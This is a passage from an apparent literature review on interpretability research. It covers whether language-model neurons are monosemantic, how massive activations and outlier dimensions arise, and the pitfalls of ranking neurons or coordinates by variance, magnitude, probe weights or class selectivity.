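Tigges and colleagues, among them Cammarata, followed with a more technical paper in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. To find what a neuron does, they traced which earlier components drive it and how later components use its output, then grouped these cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one whose causal effect was overwhelmingly larger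 than the others'. The rest had a few. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They still call some neurons "genuinely polysemantic".

They also tested how many neurons the model needs at once. For each token and layer, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons of the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If most activations matter this little, describing a neuron by its strong activations leaves out little of what it does.

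The lowest estimate of mixing comes from Anthropic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

These numbers support the same conclusion, but each measures something different. Cammarata counted the jobs of a pole, Tigges and colleagues counted modes of computation, and Shone and Dunlap counted how often a neuron added two concepts together. A neuron with five unrelated triggers could do badly on the first two measures and still pass the third.

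### More neurons per token in larger models

The sparsity result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within that limit.

In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. By that measure, larger models are sparser. But the largest model also has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold. All four families of dense models, which use the whole MLP for every token, showed a rise:

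| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

A fixed percentage is a slightly stricter limit for a larger model because its baseline loss is lower, but this difference is unlikely to explain a twentyfold rise.

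The numbers are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, but they are harder to reconcile with the idea that larger models have more specialised neurons. Suppose a small model has one neuron for cars and a larger one has ten, each for a different kind of car. A sentence about a taxi would activate one neuron in either model, so the number of active neurons would stay the same while their share fell. Since the number of active neurons actually rises, larger models must either represent more things about each token or use more neurons for each thing.

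inneratom-ai also recalculated the figure for the model that Tigges and colleagues had used. Besides the experts that the router chooses, this model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together brings the figure down to 12%. That is still fairly sparse, but it's half as much again as the original number.

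The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons seemed unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so part of the apparent specialisation came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model from the Goodfire paper, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

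### What counts as one job

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to "recursive generalization". A neuron first detects one thing, then comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. In one language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

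A chain of sensible steps can connect almost anything. 高 illustrates the idea with a neuron that begins with rapeseed flowers and extends to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. If that counts as one job, it is hard to see how any neuron could have more than one. Cammarata's best answer is to watch neurons during training and check whether new meanings appear one after another, each close to an existing one. Comparing real neurons with randomly paired concepts would also help, since people may be able to invent a connection for many of the random pairs too.

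Superposition and recursive generalization also make different predictions about which things share a neuron. In the toy models of superposition, the features that interfered with each other never occurred together. If neurons instead grow by adding neighbouring concepts, the things they respond to should often appear in similar texts. The "iy" neuron fits the second prediction better, but it is only one example.

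There are counterexamples too. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, describes three neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 270M. One responds to web styling and to conversational prose, another to chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. No obvious chain links the topics within either of the last two neurons. However, the three were chosen as illustrations and come from the smallest size of Gemma 3, which needed the largest share of its neurons per token.

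Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on what one counts as one thing, but thinks this matters little compared with why several things share a neuron. That seems right for someone who wants to know how networks learn. The reason matters less to someone who wants to use a neuron as a detector, because a neuron labelled "iy" that also fires on "do it yourself" will give false alarms however naturally it developed.

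### Whether weak activations count

The neurons Cammarata studied look less mixed when only strong activations are counted. By this standard, about 97% of the neurons in the sets Cammarata examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small. The neurons respond weakly to a wider range of things. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

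Tigges and colleagues defend the emphasis on strong activations on the grounds that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. On this view, weak activations have little influence, and giving them equal weight would be misleading.

The 2.9% rise in loss is an average, though, so it could hide large changes on some tokens. Suppose a model's loss is 2, so a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. If the rise is the same on every token, the model gives each correct token about 6% less probability, which few people would notice. But if 99% of tokens are unaffected, the loss on the remaining 1% rises by 5.8, and the probability of the correct token there falls by a factor of about 330. If refusals or insults were among that 1%, the weak activations would matter a great deal for behaviours that people want to explain.

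*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that, across several models and datasets, even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept were consistently polysemantic. But different concepts tended to produce activations of different sizes, with little overlap between them. A weak activation may therefore be the neuron's normal response to another concept, and a threshold that removes it would hide that concept.

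The choice of texts affects the count of meanings as much as the threshold does. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, posted on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asked what documents the Goodfire group had used and suggested trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron may have one meaning in ordinary text and a different one in a jailbreak. People often read neurons to catch unusual behaviour, so a count based on ordinary text is less reassuring than it sounds.

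### Inputs or effects

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in layer 28 that adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. One would call this neuron polysemantic judging by its inputs, but it has one meaning judging by its effect. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

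Judging neurons by their effects makes them more likely to seem to have a single meaning, because a neuron's output vector is fixed, whatever activates it. That vector could still promote two unrelated concepts at once, so the finding that this seldom happens is informative. But any number of unrelated inputs could still activate the same neuron.

The better measure depends on the purpose. Effects are the right measure for someone who wants to stop a model from writing "John". But this neuron can't serve as an alarm for conversations about password cracking, because it would also activate in conversations about Bible study. Such unrelated activations may be one reason for a finding in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers do.

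### One job per neuron, many neurons per job

Even if every neuron had only one function, many neurons could share the same function. The model might still perform that function without one of them, so it would be misleading to credit it to any single neuron.

Language models seem to spread most behaviours across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can see how the model recalls it, but no single neuron stores the fact. Even the simple choice between "is" and "are" took about 200 neurons in Llama. The "say a capital" neuron shows that one neuron can sometimes determine the output, but it belonged to a group of four, inside a circuit of 257.

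The 90% figure is about how many functions a neuron has. It is no evidence that a single neuron controls toxicity, because that claim is about how many neurons are involved in one function.

The best remaining argument for learned features is that they can collect the contributions of many neurons into one unit, as Bricken and colleagues' feature for Arabic script did. This is useful even if each neuron is readable by itself. Defenders of neurons reply that combining them this way introduces its own errors. Arora and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder only approximates the model and leaves part of its activity unexplained. 高 reports that in Cammarata's tests the learned features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. Both sides may be right about the models they studied, which were very different.

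Some critics think the evidence doesn't yet justify the excitement. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, mentions that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata does present it as a working hypothesis. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood. That estimate could be right even if 90% of neuron poles have one main job, because a list of what 286,000 neurons respond to doesn't explain how they work together to produce the next word.

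### Neurons, not coordinates

All the 2026 results for language models concern MLP neurons. None of them makes it more likely that a coordinate of the residual stream, or of an embedding, has one meaning. The comparison by Arora and colleagues is evidence against it, because circuits built from the entries of the MLP's output were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the hidden units of the same MLPs. Unlike the output, the hidden units have a privileged basis.

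Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained model, but not in its MLP neurons. One of Linsefors's reasons is that features in superposition interfere with one another, and a network that stored everything this way would have too much noise. Another is that the residual stream needs compression far more, because every layer writes to it and it has fewer dimensions than a single MLP layer has neurons.

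If 286,000 neurons are 21.5% of the total, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. All of them write to a residual stream with only a few thousand coordinates, and a neuron's output vector generally has an entry for each coordinate. On a single token, one coordinate therefore receives contributions from hundreds of thousands of neurons. Its value is the sum of these contributions, so it can be hard to interpret even if each neuron has a clear function.

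## Choosing candidates by variance or magnitude

A model with thousands of residual-stream coordinates in each of dozens of layers has too many to examine by hand, so researchers usually start by ranking them. Two easy ways are to rank coordinates by variance (how much the value differs between tokens) or by magnitude (how far the value is from zero on average). Both can be computed from unlabelled text. But neither measures how much a coordinate affects the output, and in transformers coordinates often rank high for reasons that have little to do with any concept.

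### Variance is not influence

A coordinate can affect the output only through the layers that come after it. For a small change,

change in output ≈ change in coordinate × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which an output, such as the logit of the word "terrible", changes as the coordinate increases and everything else stays the same.

Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 20 and a gradient of 0.001, so a typical swing moves the logit by 0.02. Another has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a gradient of 1, so a typical swing moves the logit by 0.5. The second coordinate has 25 times as much influence, but a ranking by variance would put the first far ahead because its variance is 1,600 times as large (400 against 0.25).

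The variance of an MLP neuron's activation is also partly arbitrary. If someone multiplies a gated neuron's up-projection weights w_in by c and divides its output vector w_out by c, the neuron still adds the same vector to the residual stream. But its activation is c times as large and its variance c² times as large, so a factor of 10 raises the variance 100-fold. One could therefore put any neuron whose activation varies at the top of the ranking without changing the model's behaviour. The gradient with respect to the activation shrinks by the same factor, so the standard deviation times the gradient stays the same.

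Training does favour some values of c over others. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, tends to make w_in and w_out similar in length. This reflects a preference for small weights and gives no information about what the neuron represents.

The same trick doesn't quite work for a coordinate of the residual stream, because RMSNorm rescales the vector by its length, which depends on every coordinate. Rotation has a similar effect, though. If one coordinate has a variance of 400 and another is always zero, rotating the two by 45 degrees gives each a variance of 200, and the rest of the model's weights can be adjusted to compensate exactly.

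### Coordinates that dominate similarity

Researchers often compare two tokens by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. It is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cosine similarity of u and v = sum over i of u_i × v_i / (length of u × length of v)

A single large coordinate can dominate the cosine similarity between two tokens' vectors. Suppose one coordinate is 100 for every token, and the other 767 are each 1 or −1 at random. Any two tokens then have a similarity of about 10,000 / 10,767, or 0.93, even though their other coordinates are unrelated.

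Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that this happens in real models. They measured how much each coordinate contributed to the similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four early transformers with 768 coordinates each. In the later layers, one to five "rogue dimensions" dominated the similarity. A single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average similarity in two layers of XLNet, and three coordinates contributed 97% in the last layer of GPT-2.

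A coordinate that is large but constant would make all tokens look alike without affecting how pairs of tokens rank by similarity. Some of the rogue dimensions also affected this ranking. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from the last layer of XLNet, similarities computed from the other 767 explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original similarities.

They then set each coordinate in the last four layers to zero and measured how far the model's predictions moved. The coordinates that dominated similarity did not have a dominant effect on the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation. So someone who picked a candidate this way might well attribute a concept to a coordinate that tracks punctuation.

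### One coordinate that nearly solves a task

In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023), Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff give the best evidence for choosing high-variance coordinates. They define an outlier dimension as one with at least five times the average variance. They fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) and whether two questions are duplicates (QQP). They then classified each sentence using only the highest-variance coordinate of its vector, according to whether its value was above or below a threshold.

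| Task | GPT-2, full model | GPT-2, one coordinate | BERT, full model | BERT, one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 77.6% |
| QNLI | 87.8% | 85.9% | 90.1% | 69.7% |
| QQP | 89.4% | 86.9% | 90.1% | 68.3% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 78.9% | 74.1% | 84.8% | 76.0% |
| RTE (entailment) | 61.6% | 59.7% | 61.0% | 55.6% |

In GPT-2, the largest outlier dimension alone was nearly as accurate as the full model on most of the tasks, but in BERT it was not. On QNLI, BERT's largest outlier alone lost about 22% of the full model's accuracy, whereas its fifth largest lost 0.56%. A researcher who tested just the largest outlier would have missed a dimension that nearly matched the full model, although that dimension could be identified only by testing the others too.

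Accuracy rose strongly with variance across coordinates, so in these models variance is a useful guide to which coordinates the answer can be read from. This is probably because fine-tuning on a two-way decision pushes the two groups of sentences apart, so the difference between them makes up much of the variance. The result doesn't contradict Timkey and van Schijndel, who studied models that had not been fine-tuned and had to predict words from a large vocabulary.

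Rudman and colleagues go further and suggest that the value of a single outlier dimension drives the model's decisions. The threshold experiment can't establish that, because the classifier may rely on other coordinates that contain the same answer.

Calling such a coordinate a sentiment detector would also be a mistake, because the same coordinates were outliers whatever the task. GPT-2's three largest outliers before fine-tuning were still its three largest afterwards. Across all five tasks and four random seeds, only eight different coordinates in GPT-2 qualified as outliers, and some qualified in every run. A coordinate that separates good reviews from bad ones in one run and duplicate questions from different ones in another doesn't stand for either concept. Fine-tuning seems to reuse coordinates that were already large.

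### Huge values that hardly change

In larger language models, the most extreme values appear on a few coordinates at a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, such values occur only on coordinates 1,415 and 2,533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The larger of the two averages 2,557, while the median magnitude is about 0.2.

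These numbers barely depend on the text. The standard deviation of the larger one is 141, or about 5.5% of its average. To find out whether the model needs them, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed at most four values in the layer where they first appear:

| Change to LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | Average accuracy on five question sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
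| Set massive activations to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set them to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The model therefore depends on these values being large, but it loses almost nothing when they stop varying with the input. They work like a bias, a constant that a layer adds whatever its input. A detector must take different values when its concept is present and when it is absent, so a massive activation can't be one. Yet it comes first when coordinates are ranked by magnitude or by the damage from setting them to zero.

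RMSNorm helps explain the damage. The first token's vector has values of 2,557 and about −1,507 on two of its 4,096 coordinates, so the normalisation divides every entry by roughly 46. An ordinary entry of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.004, and later layers receive nearly the same vector whatever the first word was. Removing the two large values reverses this shrinking, so later layers no longer receive that constant vector. The gradient formula fails here because the change is so large. Timkey and van Schijndel instead set coordinates to zero after the normalisation, which left the scaling of the others unchanged.

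The constant matters mainly for attention. An attention head's weights over the tokens must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. It usually puts it on an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and similar models the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. When Sun, Chen and colleagues gave the attention blocks their own bias, the models learned without developing massive activations.

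Massive activations and outlier dimensions are different things, though papers often mention them together. A massive activation is a single value at a particular token, whereas an outlier dimension is large or variable across many tokens. Using an earlier definition based on magnitude, Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B. These did not include dimensions 1,415 and 2,533, where the model's massive activations occur.

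Other constants in the residual stream matter too. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, found that the stream's average direction keeps most MLP neurons switched off in Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters). Removing that direction at one layer made strong activations about nine times as common. Moving the same amount of signal onto a random direction released the neurons almost as much, so their thresholds depend on the specific direction rather than on the stream having any large component. Separately, removing the average direction raised the model's loss by 0.493, whereas replacing the massive coordinates with constants raised it by 0.086. The second increase is small, but it suggests that the massive coordinates aren't purely constant in every model.

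### How they get so large

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (March 2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the massive activations of several Llama and Qwen models to one or two early layers. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear operation to it in every prompt. This turns its vector towards one direction. In Llama 2 7B, an early MLP has neurons whose gate and up-projection weights are almost parallel, and the gate is in the range where Swish(z) is close to z. Each of these neurons therefore roughly squares the vector's component along that direction. Very large output weights then write the result to a few coordinates. The values stay in the residual stream until layers near the end add similar values with the opposite sign.

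In the seven models tested, at least 98.4% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced a massive activation when they came first, so it hardly matters which token that is. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found that massive activations emerge in a single layer (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B). They attribute this to the MLP together with the learned scales of the normalisation before it, and found that the first token's vector then stays almost the same across inputs.

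How large the values get depends on the training recipe. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. The largest activation was 3,818 with the standard recipe (perplexity 10.1), 12,275 without weight decay (10.4), and 92 with a different arrangement of the normalisation steps (10.0). The largest activations thus differed by up to 130-fold between models that predicted text almost equally well.

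*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) gives one explanation for why training produces massive activations. When many tokens attend to the first token, the gradients from all of them accumulate there during training. Normalisation passes back smaller gradients when the vector is larger, so a massive activation reduces the gradient that reaches the token. In support of this, damping the gradients in another way greatly reduced the massive activations but left the attention sinks in place.

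Chance determines which coordinates have the largest activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. The three largest coordinates at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. The largest coordinates are established early in training and then persist.

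The alignment of the large values with single coordinates needs a separate explanation, and Elhage and colleagues suspected the Adam optimizer. In the post on Adam and rotation described earlier, Caples and Neuhaus tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent plus momentum. They measured excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3), which is about 0 when no coordinates stand out. It rose above 100 with Adam and stayed around 0 with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

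That is one very small model, but larger ones fit the same account. McClendon and colleagues found that in Pythia-410m, the raw gradients on the weights behind the large coordinates were far too small to offset weight decay. They became large enough after Adam divided each gradient by its typical recent size, which amplifies small but persistent gradients. Ranking coordinates by magnitude therefore partly ranks them by the optimizer's effect on them.

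### Dimension 334

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, take the opposite view. They propose that coordinates become large because they specialise, and that the largest ones are therefore detectors of meaningful concepts. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with 50 questions per subject for choosing coordinates and another 50 for testing them. The score of a coordinate in a subject is

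score = average over layers and questions of |average of the coordinate's value over the tokens|

Roh and colleagues kept the 100 coordinates with the highest scores. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 coordinates, dimension 334 scored highest for both high-school mathematics and high-school biology. They describe it as a marker of the subject because its value is high on words such as "mathematics", "biology" and "Krebs".

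The values of dimension 334 suggest something less specific. It is about 2,048 on the start token, a marker placed before every prompt, and 326 on the first word, "The". It is 147 on "biology", but also 131 on "school" and 118 on "questions". Its overall score in biology is 115, so "questions" is roughly average and "biology" is only 28% above average. The dimension ranks first mostly because its values include a large constant. It rises somewhat on content words, including some, such as "harvested" and "inches", that don't identify a subject.

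The ranking as a whole isn't very specific to the subject either. Roh and colleagues list ten leading coordinates for biology questions and ten for mathematics questions, and eight coordinates appear in both lists.

Roh and colleagues describe dimension 1046, one of the two that appear only on the mathematics list, as a detector of numbers and symbols, based on the tokens where its value is highest. In a question about an equilateral triangle, its highest value is 0.4, on the digit 2, and nearly all the others are negative. The score ignores the sign, so the dimension must be on the list mostly because of tokens where it is strongly negative. The tokens used to label it are the ones where it is closest to zero. It may still carry information about numbers, but its magnitude is no evidence of that.

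#### Does masking confirm the ranking?

To test whether the coordinates matter, Roh and colleagues set one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer. Gemma-2-2B's average accuracy was 56.5% before the change. It fell by 11.4 points when they zeroed the top coordinate, 3.4 for the fifth and 0.6 for the hundredth.

Results for one subject are very noisy, because with 50 questions each question is worth 2 points and an accuracy of 57% has a standard error of √(0.57 × 0.43 / 50), or about 7 points. Averaging over 57 subjects reduces the standard error to about 0.9 points, so the drop for the top coordinate is real, but the drop for the hundredth could easily be chance.

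They also ranked all the coordinates in each subject by the damage from masking, and treated this ranking as the ground truth. At rank 100, the average drop was 2.3 points, or about one question. At the other end of the ranking, masking 38 coordinates raised accuracy by at least 2 points. The model is unlikely to have 38 coordinates that make it worse at each subject, so changes of this size are probably noise.

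The top of that ranking is more reliable. On average, 89% of the ten most damaging coordinates were among the 100 with the highest scores, compared with about 4% if the two lists were unrelated. Magnitude therefore predicts the damage from masking, but this would be expected even if large coordinates had no meaning, because setting a coordinate to zero changes larger coordinates more.

The results for Qwen3-8B look like the effect of removing massive activations. Masking the second coordinate on the list reduced accuracy from 73% to 23%, which is no better than guessing among four answers, while masking the fifth changed it by 0.2 points. The second coordinate is not specialised in any one subject, since masking it ruined performance in all of them. Replacing the coordinates with their averages would have shown how much of the damage came from losing a constant and how much from losing information.

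Roh and colleagues included a useful control: they masked a coordinate of the same rank from another subject's list. At rank 3, masking the subject's own coordinate lowered the score by 5.2 points, and masking the other subject's coordinate lowered it by 1.9. The gap was about 1.5 points at ranks 5 and 10, and less than 1 point at ranks 15 and 20. This is some evidence that a few coordinates matter more to one subject than to others, although only the gap at rank 3 is large compared with the noise. The comparison can't support the claims about dimension 334, because it starts at rank 3 and because 334 ranks first in several subjects.

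They also tried steering on the exam questions. They took the average difference in activations between questions the model got right and those it got wrong, and added it either to all coordinates or only to the highest-ranked ones. The restricted version raised accuracy by 3.1 points and the full version by 1.5. But they chose the best settings for each subject on the test questions, from 50 combinations for the restricted version and 10 for the full one. When they fixed the number of coordinates at 100, the restricted version gained 1.47 points and the full version 1.51.

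#### Are the tokens unusual?

The claim about what each coordinate means is based on the 100 tokens with the highest values for that coordinate. GPT-4o-mini sorted these tokens into classes. For dimension 334, it labelled 84% of them as biology in the biology questions and 53% as mathematics in the mathematics questions.

Such a share means little without the base rate, which is the share of all tokens in those questions that would get the same labels. If 20% of all tokens in the biology questions counted as biology, 84% would be about four times the base rate, but if 60% did, it would be only 1.4 times. Roh and colleagues don't report the base rate, and they probably raised it by telling the labeller to prefer the subject's own classes whenever a token was relevant. They also left special tokens out of this analysis, so the value of 2,048 on the start token counted towards the ranking but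 was missing from the evidence about what the coordinate means.

Some of the evidence is also the same observation repeated. Every biology prompt begins with the same sentence, which ends in "high school biology". The model processes text from left to right, so later text can't affect the values at these words, and "biology" has the same value in every prompt. A high value there in 50 prompts is therefore no more evidence than a high value in one.

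Dimension 2106 is a better candidate for a dimension that represents biology. Its value is high on "ATP", "phosphorylation" and "glycerol", and its variance is 80 in biology questions, 56 in computer science and 34 in mathematics. Yet only 73% of its top tokens in the biology questions counted as biology, a smaller share than for dimension 334, which responds in every subject. This is another reason to distrust the share of on-topic top tokens as a measure of how specific a dimension is to a subject.

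### Better rankings

The easiest improvement is to exclude the start token from all calculations, along with the first full stop or line break in models such as LLaMA2-7B. Tuomi excluded the first 16 positions of each document. This isn't always enough, because other tokens can also keep a dimension's score high. In a prompt of 150 tokens, a value of 2,048 on the start token adds about 14 to the average, so dimension 334 would still score around 100 without that token.

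Standardising deals with the rest of the constant. For each coordinate, one subtracts its average over a varied collection of text and divides by its standard deviation:

standardised value = (value − average) / standard deviation

When Timkey and van Schijndel standardised the coordinates, cosine similarity agreed better with people's judgements of word similarity, and later layers no longer looked much worse than earlier ones. Rescaling a neuron by c also leaves its standardised values unchanged. But every standardised coordinate has a variance of 1, so one can no longer rank coordinates by variance and has to compare their values on text with and without the concept. Standardising also gives every coordinate equal weight, whether or not the model relies on it.

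Multiplying the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector cancels the factor c and gives the size of the neuron's contribution to the residual stream. Multiplying the standard deviation by the gradient of the chosen output gives a better estimate of influence, for both neurons and coordinates, and still takes little compute. This estimate rightly depends on which output is chosen.

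The estimate then has to be checked against a measured effect. This is preferably done by replacing a coordinate with its average, since setting it to zero would also remove any constant the model depends on. Fifty questions are too few. Reducing the standard error of an accuracy near 50% to half a point takes about 10,000 questions, although fewer are needed if the same questions are tested with and without the change. Measuring the probability of the correct answer also helps, because it can reveal changes too small to alter the model's answer. Making the same change to other coordinates of similar magnitude, including some from the lists for unrelated subjects, provides a comparison.

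## Choosing candidates by probes, selectivity or gradients

Rankings by variance or magnitude don't depend on the concept a researcher is looking for. Three other common rankings take it into account. A researcher can train a classifier to detect the concept and rank units by its weights, compare each unit's average response to different classes, or estimate how much each unit affects a chosen output. These are better starting points, but each can rank the wrong units highest. With any of them, a search through hundreds of thousands of units will also turn up some that look convincing by chance.

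### Probe weights

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained such classifiers, or probes, on two networks of a type that preceded transformers, one for translation and one for predicting text. For each label, such as "verb", the probe computes a weighted sum of all the units:

score = w₁ × unit 1 + w₂ × unit 2 + …

They ranked the units by the size of the probe's weights on them, ignoring the sign, then let the probe use only some of the units. In the translation network, a probe for English parts of speech was right 93.5% of the time with all the units, 69.8% with the top tenth and 15.8% with the bottom tenth.

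The top-ranked units were therefore the ones this probe relied on. But when Dalvi and colleagues retrained the probe on the bottom tenth of units alone, its accuracy rose to 80.6%, compared with 89.1% for the top tenth, so the lowest-ranked units evidently carry much of the same information. Much of the probes' accuracy may also come from recognising words, since a lookup table that gives each word its most common part of speech is right 91.6% of the time.

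A probe can even give a large weight to a unit that carries no information about the concept. Suppose unit 1 contains the concept plus some noise, and unit 2 contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, so their weights are equal in size.

A unit's scale also affects its rank, because training usually penalises large weights. If two units carry the same signal but one is ten times as large, a penalty on squared weights gives the larger unit ten times the weight, and a penalty on absolute weights gives it all of the weight. Unless one standardises the units first, the ranking partly favours larger units, as a ranking by magnitude does. The penalty also affects how many units a property seems to occupy, so findings about how widely properties are spread should be treated with caution. For example, *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020)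 applied a similar method to transformers and reported that some parts of speech are spread over many neurons while others, such as interjections, are concentrated in fewer.

### Readable but not used

Judging a ranking by how well a probe does with its top units mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, as Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They studied the 768 coordinates of multilingual BERT across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. They used two kinds of probe, each with its own ranking, and tested both probes with every ranking, every ranking in reverse and a random order. In about half of the combinations, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its supposedly best ranking.

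One of the probes was partly memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov detected this with a control task, training the probe to predict a random label assigned to each word. A probe that does well on this task can learn labels unrelated to grammar, so its success on the real task is weak evidence that the coordinates represent the attribute.

They then tested which coordinates the model itself uses. They shifted the top-ranked coordinates towards their average for another value of the attribute, for instance from singular to plural, and counted how often the predicted word changed in that respect but remained a form of the same word. The ranking that did best in probing with few coordinates usually did worst here. For grammatical number in Spanish, in layer 12, shifting its top 140 coordinates changed 16% of predictions in the intended way. A much simpler method ranks coordinates by the difference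 between their average values for singular and plural. It had usually done worse in the probing tests, but shifting its top 80 coordinates changed 40% of predictions in the intended way.

This supports their conclusion that readable and used information overlap but aren't the same. It's weaker evidence that the simple ranking is the best way to find used coordinates. The intervention moved each coordinate by a multiple of the difference in averages, and the simple ranking selects the coordinates with the largest differences. Intervening on those coordinates therefore changed the model most, which gave the simple ranking an advantage regardless of what the coordinates do.

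### Class selectivity

In image classifiers, researchers have often looked for units that prefer one class of picture. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this preference with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (highest class average + average over the other classes)

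A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, even if its activations are tiny. The index can also miss useful units. CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. A unit that separated the two groups perfectly would score only 0.29. The formula assumes that activations are never negative, which holds after a ReLU but not for the gated neurons of current language models. A gated neuron that averaged 1 on one class and −0.9 on the rest would score 19.

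Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and compared the damage from removing each unit with its class selectivity index. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. That negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. They warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading, though they had tested selectivity only for classes, not for simpler features.

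Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance was the wrong thing to measure. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing another unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Because waterfalls are one class among 365, that drop takes only 0.14 points off overall accuracy. Some classes also improve slightly when a unit is removed, which offsets part of the loss in the overall figure.

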